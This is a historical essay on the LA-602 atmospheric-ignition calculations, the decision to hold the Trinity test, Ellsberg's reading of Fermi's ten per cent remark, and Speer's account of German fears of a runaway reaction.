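The factor drops steeply because more collisions clear the barrier as the temperature rises. At a temperature of 1 MeV, only about one collision in 500 has the 8.5 MeV needed to clear it. At 3 MeV nearly a quarter do, and at 10 MeV about four-fifths. Above that the barrier hardly matters, and the two versions of the gain converge.

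The physicists calculated a safety factor of about 1.6 "just beyond" 10 MeV, which they called the only disquieting feature of the result. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. They also exceeded gains when the cross section was held constant, though by less than a factor of two over most of this range. Air would therefore not ignite even if nitrogen nuclei did not repel each other, provided they reacted no more often than they touched.

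The safety margin at Trinity was far larger than the factor of 1.6, which is less than engineers often want for a bridge. That factor applies at a temperature of 10 MeV, or about 116 billion kelvin, whereas the inside of a fission bomb reaches several tens of millions. At the bomb's temperature, the low probability of tunnelling suppresses the nitrogen reaction by something like a hundred powers of ten, so not one pair of nuclei in the fireball would be expected to fuse. Even at the temperature near 1 MeV that Frisch and Peierls had predicted, the factor would have been in the hundreds.

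The factor of 1.6 is what remained after the physicists had exaggerated the cross section and the energy released, so it doesn't measure how wrong they could have been about nature. If nitrogen nuclei reacted only half the time they touched, the factor would be above 3. A factor of 1.6 would be alarming only if the calculation had omitted something that raised the energy gain or cut the loss, and no choice of cross section protects against such an omission.

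### How much air a bomb would have to heat

The physicists relied partly on a ratio of 1.6, but they also asked whether a bomb could heat enough air to 10 MeV.

A small hot region would not ignite the atmosphere, because the alpha particles needed to keep it hot would escape into the cold air outside. In ordinary air, a 15 MeV alpha particle stops within about 20 centimetres. In the hot region, the electrons move too fast to take much of its energy, so it travels much further. LA-602 gives a free path of 57 metres, so the smallest region worth considering is a sphere of that radius.

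Such a sphere has a volume of about 780,000 cubic metres. It contains roughly 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons. At a temperature of 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so the nuclei alone need

4 × 10³¹ × 15 MeV = 6 × 10³² MeV

A kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if every nucleus in it splits. Dividing the energy needed to heat the air's nuclei by this figure gives 1.2 million kilograms. The electrons are cooler but much more numerous, and heating them too brings the total to about 1.5 million kilograms, the figure in LA-602. This is the mass that would have to undergo fission, not the mass of the bomb, and it assumes that all the energy heats the air.

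At Trinity about one kilogram of plutonium underwent fission. Spread over the same sphere, its energy would have come to about 12 electron-volts per nucleus, compared with the 15 million needed. The physicists also estimated that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy could go into producing such a temperature. This raises the requirement to 150 million kilograms of plutonium undergoing fission, so Trinity fell short by a factor of about a hundred million.

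This argument is much stronger than the safety factor for anyone who distrusts nuclear theory, because it depends only on the energy of fission, the density of air and a rough estimate of how far an alpha particle travels. If the free path were a fifth of the estimate, the volume would shrink by a factor of 125, and Trinity would still have been far too small.

The physicists also considered a shorter path. If the nitrogen turned into oxygen and carbon, no alpha particles would come out, and the heavier, more strongly charged products would stop in about 7 metres. The sphere would then be some 540 times smaller, and the same arithmetic gives less than three tonnes of fissioned material. That is a much less comfortable margin, though still thousands of times what Trinity used, even before allowing for the wasted 99 per cent. However, this reaction releases about 40 per cent less energy, which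 would raise the safety factor at 10 MeV from 1.6 to about 2.7, so it would have been easier to start but harder to sustain.

### The Super, and a loss that grows with the fire

LA-602 was written by people who wanted to build a much bigger bomb, the Super, which had no obvious upper limit because more deuterium would give a bigger explosion. Deuterium nuclei have a charge of 1 and make electrons radiate weakly, so more of the energy would stay in the motion of particles than in a fission bomb, and it might heat the air to a dangerous temperature. LA-602 therefore warns that a deuterium bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb.

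According to the abstract, the bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres. A rough check supports this figure. Heating the 57-metre sphere would take the energy of about 29,000 megatons of TNT. The laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), puts the yield of deuterium at about 85,000 tons of TNT per kilogram, so the bomb would need about 340 tonnes of deuterium. As a liquid, that would fill about 2,000 cubic metres, slightly less than an Olympic swimming pool. Nobody was about to build such a bomb, but it was imaginable in a way that fissioning a million kilograms of plutonium was not.

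So the physicists needed an argument that held however large the bomb was, and they found it in inverse Compton scattering. In the ordinary scattering that Arthur Compton had studied, an X-ray photon (a single packet of radiation) hits a slow electron and gives up some of its energy. When the electrons are very hot, the photon gains energy instead. Photons mostly escape a small fireball before they meet an electron, but in a large one they collide on the way out, and each collision on average transfers energy from the electrons to the radiation.

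The loss therefore grows with the size of the fire. A photon travels some tens of metres through air between collisions, so the effect becomes serious within a few hundred metres at most, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere. The bomb would have to heat a sphere wide enough to hold the alpha particles, but at that width this extra cooling also begins. The abstract ends with the claim that Compton scattering "will make a chain reaction in air impossible".

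### The caveats

The abstract begins less firmly, stating that no self-propagating chain "is likely to be started", and the last page is more cautious still. There the physicists wrote that some "less simple mode of burning" might maintain itself in the atmosphere, though they called the possibility distant. They had treated the fire as a simple wave and shown that such a wave goes out, but had not ruled out every other pattern of burning.

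"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also warned that even if a reaction stopped within a few hundred metres, the ground shock and radioactive contamination "might become catastrophic on a world-wide scale". Fusing all the nitrogen within 300 metres would release about 1.5 million megatons, some 30,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. The ratio of energy losses to gains makes such a reaction implausible too, but ruling out unlimited spreading does not automatically rule out a large local burn.

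"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to propagate, and that unlimited propagation was even less likely. It also called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations.

The request for more research cites specific problems, though scientists often end papers this way and it would be a mistake to read too much dread into it. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" had already noted that a better measurement of the nitrogen cross section would be desirable, given how far the margin shrinks near 10 MeV. The paper was written for colleagues with security clearances, not to reassure or frighten the public.

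The *Manhattan District History* is much firmer. David Hawkins, who wrote the volume on the wartime laboratory in 1946 and 1947, concluded that "science and common sense" had assured that the atmosphere could not be ignited. His main reason was that everything depended on the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which is among the best understood phenomena in physics.

This is a good reason, but it supports only part of the argument. The repulsion makes ignition absurd at the temperatures of a fission bomb. Near 10 MeV it hardly matters, and safety depends instead on the size of the nuclei, the rate of radiation and the difficulty of heating so much air. Hawkins was right about the bombs that existed, and the caveats in LA-602 apply mostly to hypothetical ones, so the two documents agree more than their tone suggests.

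Hawkins also had some doubt. He allowed that a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth remained, since matter can in theory turn into energy, but he weighed this against the general stability of matter in the universe. He added that physicists generally believed the energy of novae and supernovae, the stars that do explode, to be gravitational, though "in the almost complete absence of real knowledge". The passage is odd, coming directly after an appeal to common sense. He then discussed what he called more immediate and less spectacular dangers, the destruction and radioactive poisoning that using such bombs in war would cause.

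Hardly anyone outside the weapons programme could judge between these verdicts, because LA-602 circulated at Los Alamos and remained classified for at least 27 years. It was declassified in 1973 according to Nautilus, or in 1979 according to Wiescher and Langanke.

### What existed before Trinity

LA-602 dates from a year after the test, but the physicists had done some of the calculations earlier. It is harder than most accounts suggest to establish how much of the paper's argument they had in July 1945.

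Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report on the subject in 1943, numbered LA-001 (not to be confused with LA-1, the Serber lectures that became *The Los Alamos Primer*). It is unpublished, and historians know of it only from references in other documents. Bethe's recollection is consistent with its existence. He told Horgan that Teller put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos, and that Konopinski and a colleague wrote "one or two very good papers" which put the question to rest. Two papers would match the reports of 1943 and 1946, though Bethe was speaking almost fifty years later and gave no dates. Konopinski, like Teller, was certainly at the laboratory early enough. The conference agenda in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* lists a talk by him in April 1943 on uranium, under its code name "tube alloys".

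The best evidence of what the early work contained is Hawkins and colleagues' account of what was known when Los Alamos opened. Hawkins wrote that the question received "the most careful attention" in the early period of the project. The physicists identified the nitrogen reaction as the easiest to start. They assumed that it always had its most energetic outcome and that cross sections were as high as theory allowed. Even under these assumptions, they found that energy losses exceeded gains at any temperature. At 3 MeV, about a hundred times the temperature then thought necessary to ignite deuterium, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60.

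This is recognisably the core of LA-602. But Hawkins was writing at about the time LA-602 appeared, so he could have mistakenly attributed its argument to the earlier period.

The factor of 60 suggests that he did not. LA-602's assumptions give a factor of only about 6 at 3 MeV. If the electrons were as hot as the nuclei, they would radiate about ten times as fast, and the factor would be roughly 55. Perhaps the early calculation gave the air a single temperature, and someone later noticed that the electrons would be cooler than the nuclei. This is a guess from one number, and other differences in method could produce the same result. If it is right, Hawkins was reporting an earlier calculation that made the air look about ten times safer at 3 MeV than it was, though correcting it did not change the conclusion.

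In October 1945, three and a half months after Trinity and ten months before LA-602, Teller wrote to Fermi that careful calculations had shown "not the remotest possibility" of the Super igniting the atmosphere. Some calculation covering the Super therefore existed by then. But Teller added that he thought the risk had been greater at the first atomic test, because "our conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts".

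Teller was arguing for the Super, so he had a motive to make the old danger look larger than the new one. He also wrote that the Super would concentrate energy no more than an atomic bomb does, which is difficult to reconcile with the warning he signed the following summer that the Super might be more dangerous. Yet his remark is hard to dismiss altogether. He had raised the ignition question himself, and within months of the test he wrote that the case for safety had been weaker in July than it was in October.

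All the physics in LA-602 was available before 1946. Tunnelling, bremsstrahlung, Compton scattering and the method for calculating reaction rates in hot gases were in print before the war, and Bethe and Teller had helped to develop some of them. Bethe compared the barrier with the temperature of a bomb in 1942, and by 1943 the laboratory had very probably compared energy losses with gains. There is no comparable evidence of early work on the separate electron temperature, the 57-metre sphere or the argument from Compton scattering, which may have been worked out years before the report or been new to it.

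The missing parts of the calculation made little difference for a test of about twenty kilotons. The electrical barrier between nuclei was enough by itself to prevent ignition at any temperature the bomb could plausibly reach, and a single-temperature calculation would have given the right answer. The later refinements mattered for the Super, whose designers hoped for temperatures and yields far beyond those of a fission bomb.

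## Trinity, July 1945: who accepted the risk and why

The physicists at Los Alamos tested a bomb in July 1945 because they were not sure their plutonium design would work. Their uranium bomb fired one piece of metal into another, like a gun, and they were confident enough to use it on Hiroshima without a full-scale test. Plutonium from a reactor would have gone off too early in a gun, so they had to squeeze a ball of it with explosives from every side at once, a method called implosion. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, calls the gun bomb little more than a one-off, because enriched uranium arrived so slowly. Only implosion promised a steady supply of weapons, and a dud over Japan might have handed the enemy the plutonium.

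If nuclear explosions could ignite the air, the first one would have carried that risk wherever it took place. If only the Trinity test had been cancelled, the first explosion would have been at Hiroshima. Anyone who took the danger seriously in July 1945 therefore had to object to exploding any bomb.

### The last hours

Most of the worry at the test site was that the bomb would fail. On 14 July a trial implosion at Los Alamos, complete except for the plutonium, seemed to show that it would not work. Bethe rechecked the data and concluded that it probably would. Oppenheimer was by then so anxious that George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives division, bet him a month's salary against ten dollars that the implosion would succeed.

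Hours before the test, Fermi jokingly took wagers on whether it would destroy the world, and by some accounts he quoted separate odds on it destroying only New Mexico. General Groves was annoyed at first but, Carr reports, later decided that the talk had helped to "smooth down the frayed nerves" at base camp. Bethe gave Horgan the same explanation and thought a few people might have taken the bet. The odds would have revealed little about anyone's beliefs, because a person who bet on the world's destruction could not have collected the winnings.

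Bethe said that he never thought about ignition that morning. He worried about the initiator, the part that supplied the first neutrons, because he had helped to design it and thought it might not work.

James Conant, the chemist who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, had expected a quick flash. In his notes, which the National Security Archive reproduces, he describes a white light that seemed to fill the sky and last for seconds. His "instantaneous reaction" was that something had gone wrong and the air had ignited, a possibility "once discussed" and "jokingly referred to a few minutes earlier". The joke may well have been Fermi's. Carr puts Fermi in the control bunker, but Fermi wrote in *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945* that he was at base camp, ten miles from the bomb, where Conant was too.

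Conant's fright lasted only a moment, and he could not have known what a normal nuclear explosion looked like. The phrase "once discussed" suggests that he thought the matter was closed. Still, he was one of the most senior people there, and when the flash surprised him, atmospheric ignition was the first explanation he thought of.

### Did Fermi mean ten per cent?

Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, argues in chapter 17 of *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the scientists knew they were gambling. Much of his case rests on evidence about Fermi. The blog post *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018) reproduces the key passages, including one in which a source reports that Fermi said before the test that ignition would be a miracle and put "the chance of a miracle" at about ten per cent.

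Ellsberg takes this as a real estimate. In the interview *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he explained that Fermi accepted the results of the calculations but, as an experimentalist, thought they might have left out some important interaction. A good physicist ought to have some doubt of this kind, which concerns argument error, the chance that the reasoning behind a safety claim is wrong.

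But Ellsberg moves from one probability to another. He first gives ten per cent as Fermi's chance that the theorists had overlooked something, and a few sentences later it has become the chance of ignition. The two are related by

P(ignition) ≈ P(argument error) × P(ignition, given the error)

An oversight would have mattered only if the missed effect favoured ignition and was enormous, because at the temperature of a fission bomb the nitrogen reaction was too slow by many powers of ten. If one serious oversight in a thousand would have been enough, a ten per cent chance of a serious oversight gives a one in ten thousand chance of ignition. That would still be an appalling risk to take with everybody's life, but it is a thousandth of Ellsberg's figure.

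Fermi's remark also sounds like a joke, since one in ten is far too likely for a miracle, and people who were there remembered him joking about atmospheric ignition. Taken literally, a ten per cent chance meant an expected 230 million deaths, yet Fermi prepared scraps of paper to drop when the blast wave arrived so that he could estimate its strength. He probably did not believe the chance was one in ten, though he may still have had more doubt than Bethe, as Ellsberg says he did.

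Ellsberg has better support from Hawkins, who told him firmly that before Trinity, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nobody had confirmed by calculation that the chance of ignition was zero. Yet in his official history, Hawkins had treated ignition as ruled out. The two statements are compatible if Hawkins meant "zero" strictly, because a calculation showing that a reaction dies out depends on assumptions it cannot prove with certainty.

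*When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* argues that only a test could have given anyone confidence, much as an engineer cannot know from blueprints that a bridge will stand. By that reasoning, every first experiment would be equally alarming. The paper also ignores what physicists had already measured. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the journal put online in 2020, Bethe pointed out that the nuclei in a bomb move more slowly than those physicists routinely fire at targets in the laboratory. He would have been very cautious about extrapolating to higher energies, where new phenomena were bound to appear. Extrapolating to lower energies needed only Gamow's theory of tunnelling, which experiments on light nuclei had always confirmed.

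Teller seems to contradict this in his letter to Fermi of 31 October 1945, where he wrote that Trinity had been riskier than the Super would be. He may have meant only that by October three bombs had exploded in the air without igniting it, and physicists knew far more about how a fission bomb behaves. He added that the real danger of the Super lay in "human behavior". Late in life, in a recording for Web of Stories, he said that the wartime group had proved the air safe, "I think sufficiently", and that he was glad others had checked again after the war.

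Physicists studied the ignition question well before the test. LA-602 dates from 1946, but Bethe did his calculation in 1942, and Hawkins described careful work from the laboratory's early days. Some critics have this order wrong, including Jason Matheny, who wrote as director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that physicists did the calculations showing ignition to be impossible only after the test.

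Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, takes a position between Bethe and Ellsberg. In a comment printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), he suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by 1991 and played down both the effort and the lingering concern of 1945. He does not accept Ellsberg's whole argument, but he thinks Ellsberg shows that people at the time could not dismiss the idea as nonsense. Bethe's own words support this a little. Soon after the war, according to Time, Bethe told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea. Thirty years later he called it "simply impossible", though he may only have been more careful in front of senators.

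### Who decided

Oppenheimer and Compton had agreed in 1942 to keep working while studying the danger. That left the decision of whether to explode a bomb until they had one. No record shows anyone making that decision with ignition in mind.

In March 1943, Oppenheimer listed questions for the new laboratory on the back of a letter from his trust officer, including "What are the chances of initiating thermonuclear reactions? What would this do?" He may have been thinking of the Super, the atmosphere or both. Two years later, the decision to hold a test was a technical one. Kenneth Bainbridge, the test director, recalled that Oppenheimer and most of the group and division leaders considered a test essential because the step from theory and small experiments to a working implosion bomb was so large.

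Groves set the date. The final decision, in the early hours of 16 July, depended on the weather, because rain would have washed concentrated radioactive debris onto people living nearby. At about 4:45 the forecaster called the conditions for 5:30 "possible but not ideal", and the senior leaders decided to go ahead. For the last 45 seconds Donald Hornig, a young chemist, stood at a switch that could stop the firing, but he received no order to use it.

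A few people ran the test, and none of them seems to have thought he was accepting a risk to mankind. They had treated the question of atmospheric ignition as closed for so long that no one still counted it among the test's risks.

### Who was told

Ellsberg says there is no evidence that President Truman or any other senior official in Washington heard before the test that there was any real chance of ignition. But Serber remembered the idea reaching Washington in a 1942 document.

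They can both be right, because "Washington" could mean many different people. Compton wrote to the capital that September about the new ideas from Berkeley. Conant clearly knew of the possibility, and Groves knew enough about it to be annoyed with Fermi. The question had therefore reached the men who managed the project for the government, but no surviving evidence shows that it reached Roosevelt, Truman or Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Such evidence might still turn up. Oppenheimer's August 1942 summary remains classified, and a worried official could have raised the matter in conversation.

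Stimson certainly heard about the test afterwards, since a coded telegram reached him at Potsdam within hours. Two days later Groves (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, told him that it had been "successful beyond the most optimistic expectations". Groves enclosed his deputy Thomas Farrell's description of the tense scene in the control shelter, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces in *Groves & Farrell Watching Trinity*. Teller's October letter also entered the War Department's files, among the papers of a panel of scientists that advised on atomic policy, but by then the test had taken place without igniting the atmosphere.

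Telling Truman might not have changed much, because he could not have checked the physics and honest advisers would have told him that their best theorists had found ignition impossible. But he or Stimson could have asked how sure the theorists were and who else had checked, and ordered a second opinion. Unlike Bethe and Teller, neither had a calculation of his own to defend, though both were trying to win a war and so were hardly neutral.

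### Was the checking good enough?

Ord credits the scientists with taking the fear seriously and putting some of their best people on it, but he criticizes the conditions in which they worked. Secrecy ruled out external review, so the first atomic bomb got less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper does. The scientists wanted their country to have the weapon, which exposed them to motivated thinking. And it was arguably not for one nation, let alone a few physicists, to decide for everyone else that the checking had been thorough enough.

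He suggests two things they could have done without telling outsiders. A "red team" could have made the strongest case against proceeding, including the argument that even a small remaining risk was too much. A separate group could have worked on the problem from scratch to see whether it reached the same answer for the same reasons.

The second proposal would probably have taken little work. Konopinski and a colleague or two had done most of the wartime work on the question. Compton's laboratory in Chicago had able theorists with security clearances, and nearly three years passed between the Berkeley meeting and the test. Although good theorists were scarce and implosion needed them, a few weeks of two or three people's time would not have delayed the bomb noticeably.

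The red team is harder to judge, because the project already had something like one in the arguments between Teller and Bethe. Both were capable opponents, but their argument over ignition ended quickly, and Teller then changed sides and helped write the case for safety. After that, nobody had the job of arguing that ignition was a danger. Bethe, who had given his verdict in 1942, went on to head the Theoretical Division.

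Johnson (2016), a law professor, opens *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* with Trinity, where the scientists considered whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, then "wagered it would not and threw the switch". Johnson argues more generally that government agencies judge the dangers of their own experiments badly. American regulators often step in when a private activity has a one in a million chance of killing a single person, yet agencies leave themselves free to decide what risks their own research may impose on everybody. Johnson blames self-interest, scientists' limited objectivity about their own work, and common errors in reasoning about tiny probabilities.

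Self-interest explains less at Trinity than in Johnson's other cases. An agency has a weak incentive to be careful when other people would bear the harm, but ignition would have killed the physicists first, so they had a strong reason to get the answer right. Ord's worry about motivated thinking still applies, because enthusiasm for the bomb could have biased their beliefs and led them to stop checking too soon, even if it made them no more willing to die.

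*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, an essay written partly in reply to Ord, defends the physicists on the grounds that Bethe, Teller and Oppenheimer did the calculations and went over them together rather than assuming that things would work out. The author concedes that Ord may be right that nobody should ever bet the fate of the world, but sees "quite an admirable account of security and care" in the middle of a wartime race.

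This seems a fair judgement of the people, but it doesn't answer Ord's point about who should decide. The Americans needed the world's permission, or something close to it, unless the danger was nil. The calculation was supposed to establish whether it was, and the same small group did the calculation, judged whether it was good enough and set off the bomb.

### Why the work went on after Germany fell

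The argument for racing had been the threat of a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had good evidence that no such bomb existed. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos when he learned this. Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, about nine hours before a crew in New Mexico set off a hundred tons of TNT as a rehearsal for Trinity. Asked why the scientists did not stop then, Ellsberg told The Real News Network that they "worked harder".

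The war with Japan was still going on, and the battle for Okinawa was at its height. Ellsberg believes Japan's leaders were already seeking peace terms, but he accepts that Oppenheimer and his colleagues did not know this. They saw an enemy fighting very hard and a weapon that might end the war.

The other pressure was diplomatic. Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and Groves wanted him to know before the bargaining began whether the United States had a working bomb. According to Carr, the test was not to be postponed for any reason. Ellsberg also argues, though this is disputed, that Truman and his circle hurried because the end of the war would remove their excuse for demonstrating the bomb on a city.

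The reasons for testing in July 1945, such as having a result by the start of the Potsdam conference, were weaker than the fear in 1940 of facing Hitler without a counter-threat. With Germany defeated, no other country was within years of a bomb, so American restraint would have postponed the danger for everyone, which nobody could have counted on in 1942.

Some scientists objected that spring. A committee under the Nobel laureate James Franck advised against using the bomb without warning, and Szilard gathered signatures for a petition. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the committee's report, lay awake wondering whether to tell the newspapers. In Ellsberg's account, they were worried about the burning of cities and an arms race with the Soviet Union. He does not mention them raising ignition, and he surely would have if they had. Even the scientists most willing to object do not seem to have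 considered it a current concern, though secrecy between laboratories may have kept some of them from hearing of it.

### A break-even calculation

How much risk of extinction could the war have justified? Suppose that having the bomb lowers the chance of an enemy victory by Δq, and that such a victory would be b times as bad as extinction, where b is less than 1. Exploding the bomb carries a chance p of killing everyone. Measured in units of extinction, going ahead costs p and gains Δq × b, so the highest tolerable risk is roughly

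p* = Δq × b

The table uses some invented inputs. In the 1942 column, the bomb is assumed to cut the chance of enemy victory by 30 percentage points, and in the July 1945 column by 0.1 points. World population is 2.3 billion.

| How bad an enemy victory would be | b | Tolerable risk, 1942 | Tolerable risk, July 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent tyranny, half as bad as extinction | 0.5 | 15 in 100 | 5 in 10,000 |
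| 100 million deaths, counting only people then alive | 0.04 | 12 in 1,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| The same deaths, if extinction also costs 1,000 future lives for each person alive | 0.00004 | 12 in a million | 4 in 100 million |

The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of nearly four million, though none of the inputs is absurd. Most of the spread comes from b, which depends on two questions no physicist could have settled, whether people not yet born count and whether a tyranny would ever end.

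Compton's threshold of three in a million is stricter than five of the six answers. It implies a b of 0.00001 with the 1942 inputs and 0.003 with the July 1945 inputs. The limit looks extremely cautious at the start of the project but fairly ordinary by the end, because by then there was much less left for the bomb to prevent.

By July 1945 Japan was not going to win, so the bomb's benefit was a shorter war. If the bomb saved half a million lives, the break-even risk of igniting the atmosphere was about 1 in 4,600 counting only people then alive, or 2 in 10 million counting future people as well.

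A more realistic option was to wait a month while somebody else checked the physics. Suppose another month of war would have killed 200,000 people. The delay would then have been worthwhile only if the check reduced the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 11,500, or about 1 in 11.5 million on the longer view. On either view, someone as sure as Bethe would have refused to wait, and rightly so given that belief. Anyone who took Fermi's ten per cent literally should have stopped the work entirely.

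### What urgency did

The war may have made the physicists willing to run a risk they would have refused in peacetime, or they may have thought there was no risk and been too hurried to test that belief as hard as they should have.

Fallout is a useful comparison because, unlike atmospheric ignition, it was a danger that the people running the test believed in, and they accepted some of it to meet a deadline. Carr describes an evacuation force of 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles, and a false press release about exploding gas shells for use if they had to move people out. Shortly before the test, the doctors set the radiation level that would trigger an evacuation at 15 roentgens an hour, and wrote in their notes that they had "raised" it. The leaders delayed the shot for an hour and a half because of rain, then went ahead in weather that nobody liked.

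Nobody is known to have set such a limit for ignition in 1945, or to have argued about one. Germany's surrender cuts the tolerable risk in the table by a factor of 300, so it should have mattered to anyone consciously trading extinction against defeat, yet no one reopened the question. They may have believed the risk was nil, in which case no change in the benefit would have made a difference to them, or they may simply have stopped thinking about the problem. The lack of discussion in 1945 is consistent with both explanations.

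The second explanation fits the evidence better, but it overstates the role of urgency. The theorists had three years, and a second team would have taken few resources, but it was awkward to arrange under secrecy and seemed pointless because they were confident. Urgency mattered most in the final weeks, when Groves had a test date to meet, even though the German threat had gone and a pause would have been easier to defend than at any time since 1942.

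## The German and Soviet programmes: what rivals knew of the same danger

In June 1942, a month before Oppenheimer's group met at Berkeley, German officials asked their physicists about an atomic bomb and came away worried that a reaction might not stop. The Americans worried about fusion in the nitrogen of the air, while the Germans, as far as anyone can reconstruct, worried about fission running out of control.

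The story comes from Albert Speer, Hitler's minister of armaments. In *Inside the Third Reich*, Speer (1970) recalled a lunch that April at which General Friedrich Fromm told him that Germany could win only with a weapon that had totally new effects, and that some scientists were on the track of one. Speer and three military chiefs went to hear them at Harnack House in Berlin. An introduction to Heisenberg (1995), the text of an earlier wartime lecture, dates the meeting to 4 June.

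Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German uranium project, told Speer that there was no theoretical obstacle to a bomb, but that production would take at least two years even with full support. Speer asked what the physicists needed, and a few weeks later they requested several hundred thousand marks and some steel and nickel. Speer was "rather put out" by how little they wanted and suggested one or two million marks, but they could not use more than they had requested.

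On 23 June Speer reported to Hitler, very briefly, because he knew Hitler's taste for fantastic projects. Speer wrote that he had asked Heisenberg whether physicists could be sure of controlling a fission reaction or whether it might continue unchecked, and that he never got a definite answer. By Speer's account, Hitler was not pleased at the thought of ruling a planet that had turned into "a glowing star". At other times Hitler joked that the scientists might one day set the globe on fire, though he would certainly not live to see it.

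### How far to trust the story

Speer published this more than 25 years later, after serving a prison sentence for war crimes, and he had reasons to make Hitler look foolish and himself sensible. The chapter portrays Hitler as learning about nuclear physics from his photographer, and the joke about the burning globe fits that portrait. By Speer's count, fission came up only once, and very briefly, in the 2,200 recorded points of his conferences with Hitler, so the account of Hitler's reaction seems to rest on Speer's memory alone.

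Speer's memory was not perfect. He calls Heisenberg a future Nobel prize winner, though Heisenberg had received the prize in 1933. He also has Heisenberg say that Europe had only one cyclotron, the machine physicists used to make new elements, and that it was in Paris. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, count two in England and one in Copenhagen by 1939. Perhaps Heisenberg was exaggerating the shortage and Speer reported him correctly. In the same chapter, Speer suggests that Germany might have had a bomb in 1945 but also that it could not have had one before 1947.

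Even if the account is accurate word for word, it is unclear what Heisenberg failed to rule out. Speer could have been asking about a reactor, and a careful physicist in 1942 would not have guaranteed that a reactor nobody had built would stay under control. A runaway reactor would wreck itself and poison its surroundings, but it could not turn the Earth into a star, because ordinary rock, water and air cannot sustain a fission chain reaction. Heisenberg certainly knew this. His group could not sustain a chain reaction even in uranium surrounded by heavy water, which they had chosen to make one easier to achieve.

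So Speer or Hitler may have extended the danger from a reactor to the whole planet. Or Heisenberg may never have thought the matter through. His account of a nuclear explosive, which Popp and colleagues say fills half a page of a 42-page report on reactors, describes something more like an exploding reactor than a bomb.

### Why Germany did not build a bomb

Some later writers give three reasons why Germany held back: the time a bomb would take, the shortage of materials and labour, and Heisenberg's failure to assure Speer that a chain reaction could be controlled. Speer leaves out the last of these when he explains the decision, citing the time needed, the strain on the economy, air raids and Hitler's contempt for "Jewish physics". He says the physicists themselves suggested abandoning the bomb project in the autumn of 1942, after telling him to expect nothing for three or four years. Inside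 Science, which quotes the "glowing star" remark, also attributes the decision largely to logistics.

Speer's next decision is better evidence than his memory of what people said. He authorised work on a "uranium motor", a reactor to propel machinery, which the navy wanted for submarines. If the leadership had feared that fission could escape control and consume the Earth, it would have had strong reason not to fund a reactor.

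Practical obstacles alone were enough to prevent a German bomb. Popp and colleagues put the wartime budget of the German uranium project at about 10 million marks, against 2 billion for the V-2 rocket, and conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach. One American separation plant used 1.85 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in about two years, roughly 2 per cent of what Germany generated in 1943. Bombers could hardly have missed a plant of that size. A few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if a determined effort had begun by about the middle of 1940. Germany had enough uranium. In 1943 Speer released about 1,200 tonnes of it for ammunition, more than twice what Ord says the American plutonium programme used. But German industry turned less than 14 tonnes into metal during the war, while the American pilot reactor at Oak Ridge held 100 tonnes.

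In December 1941, as the Russian front deteriorated, the German government ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for use in the war. According to *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, the army's review of the uranium work found that bombs could not be ready in time to influence the outcome. Heisenberg also cited the time required in an interview reproduced by Stadt Haigerloch, the town where his group built its last reactor. He estimated that the heavy water would take one to three years and the plutonium three more, so the physicists could tell the government "with the best conscience in the world" not to expect a bomb for about five years.

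Historians agree on most of this but disagree about the scientists. Much of the dispute concerns the conversations of ten captured Germans, which British intelligence secretly recorded at Farm Hall, an English country house, in 1945. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) describes the competing accounts. Thomas Powers portrayed Heisenberg as a resister who kept the bomb from Hitler, while Paul Lawrence Rose considered him morally equal to the worst of the Nazis. Mark Walker, whose account most historians accept, found neither a conspiracy to withhold the bomb nor a German equivalent of the Manhattan Project, because both officials and scientists expected the war to end before a bomb could be built. Popp and colleagues dispute Walker's view that the scientists worked as hard as they could. They argue that the project never started, and that it lacked above all an equivalent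 of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, which would have told officials what they were being asked to fund. Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's latest book in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the reasons Germany did not build a bomb.

None of these explanations includes the fear of a runaway reaction. The German scientists also left it out of the joint memorandum they wrote two days after Hiroshima, in which they said that a bomb had not appeared feasible with the technical means available in Germany. They wanted an honourable explanation for not having built one, and a refusal to risk the planet would have been far more honourable than a lack of equipment.

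Hitler's unease therefore seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient to keep Germany from building a bomb. Germany lacked the time and the plants anyway. Had a bomb been two months from completion, it is hard to believe that a joke about a burning globe would have stopped him, and Speer was sure that he would not have hesitated to use one on England.

### Racing an opponent who was not racing

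Speer gave up the bomb by the autumn of 1942, just before the Americans began to spend heavily. Groves took over the Manhattan Project that September, and more than 99 per cent of American wartime spending on the bomb came after that, in a race that Germany had left.

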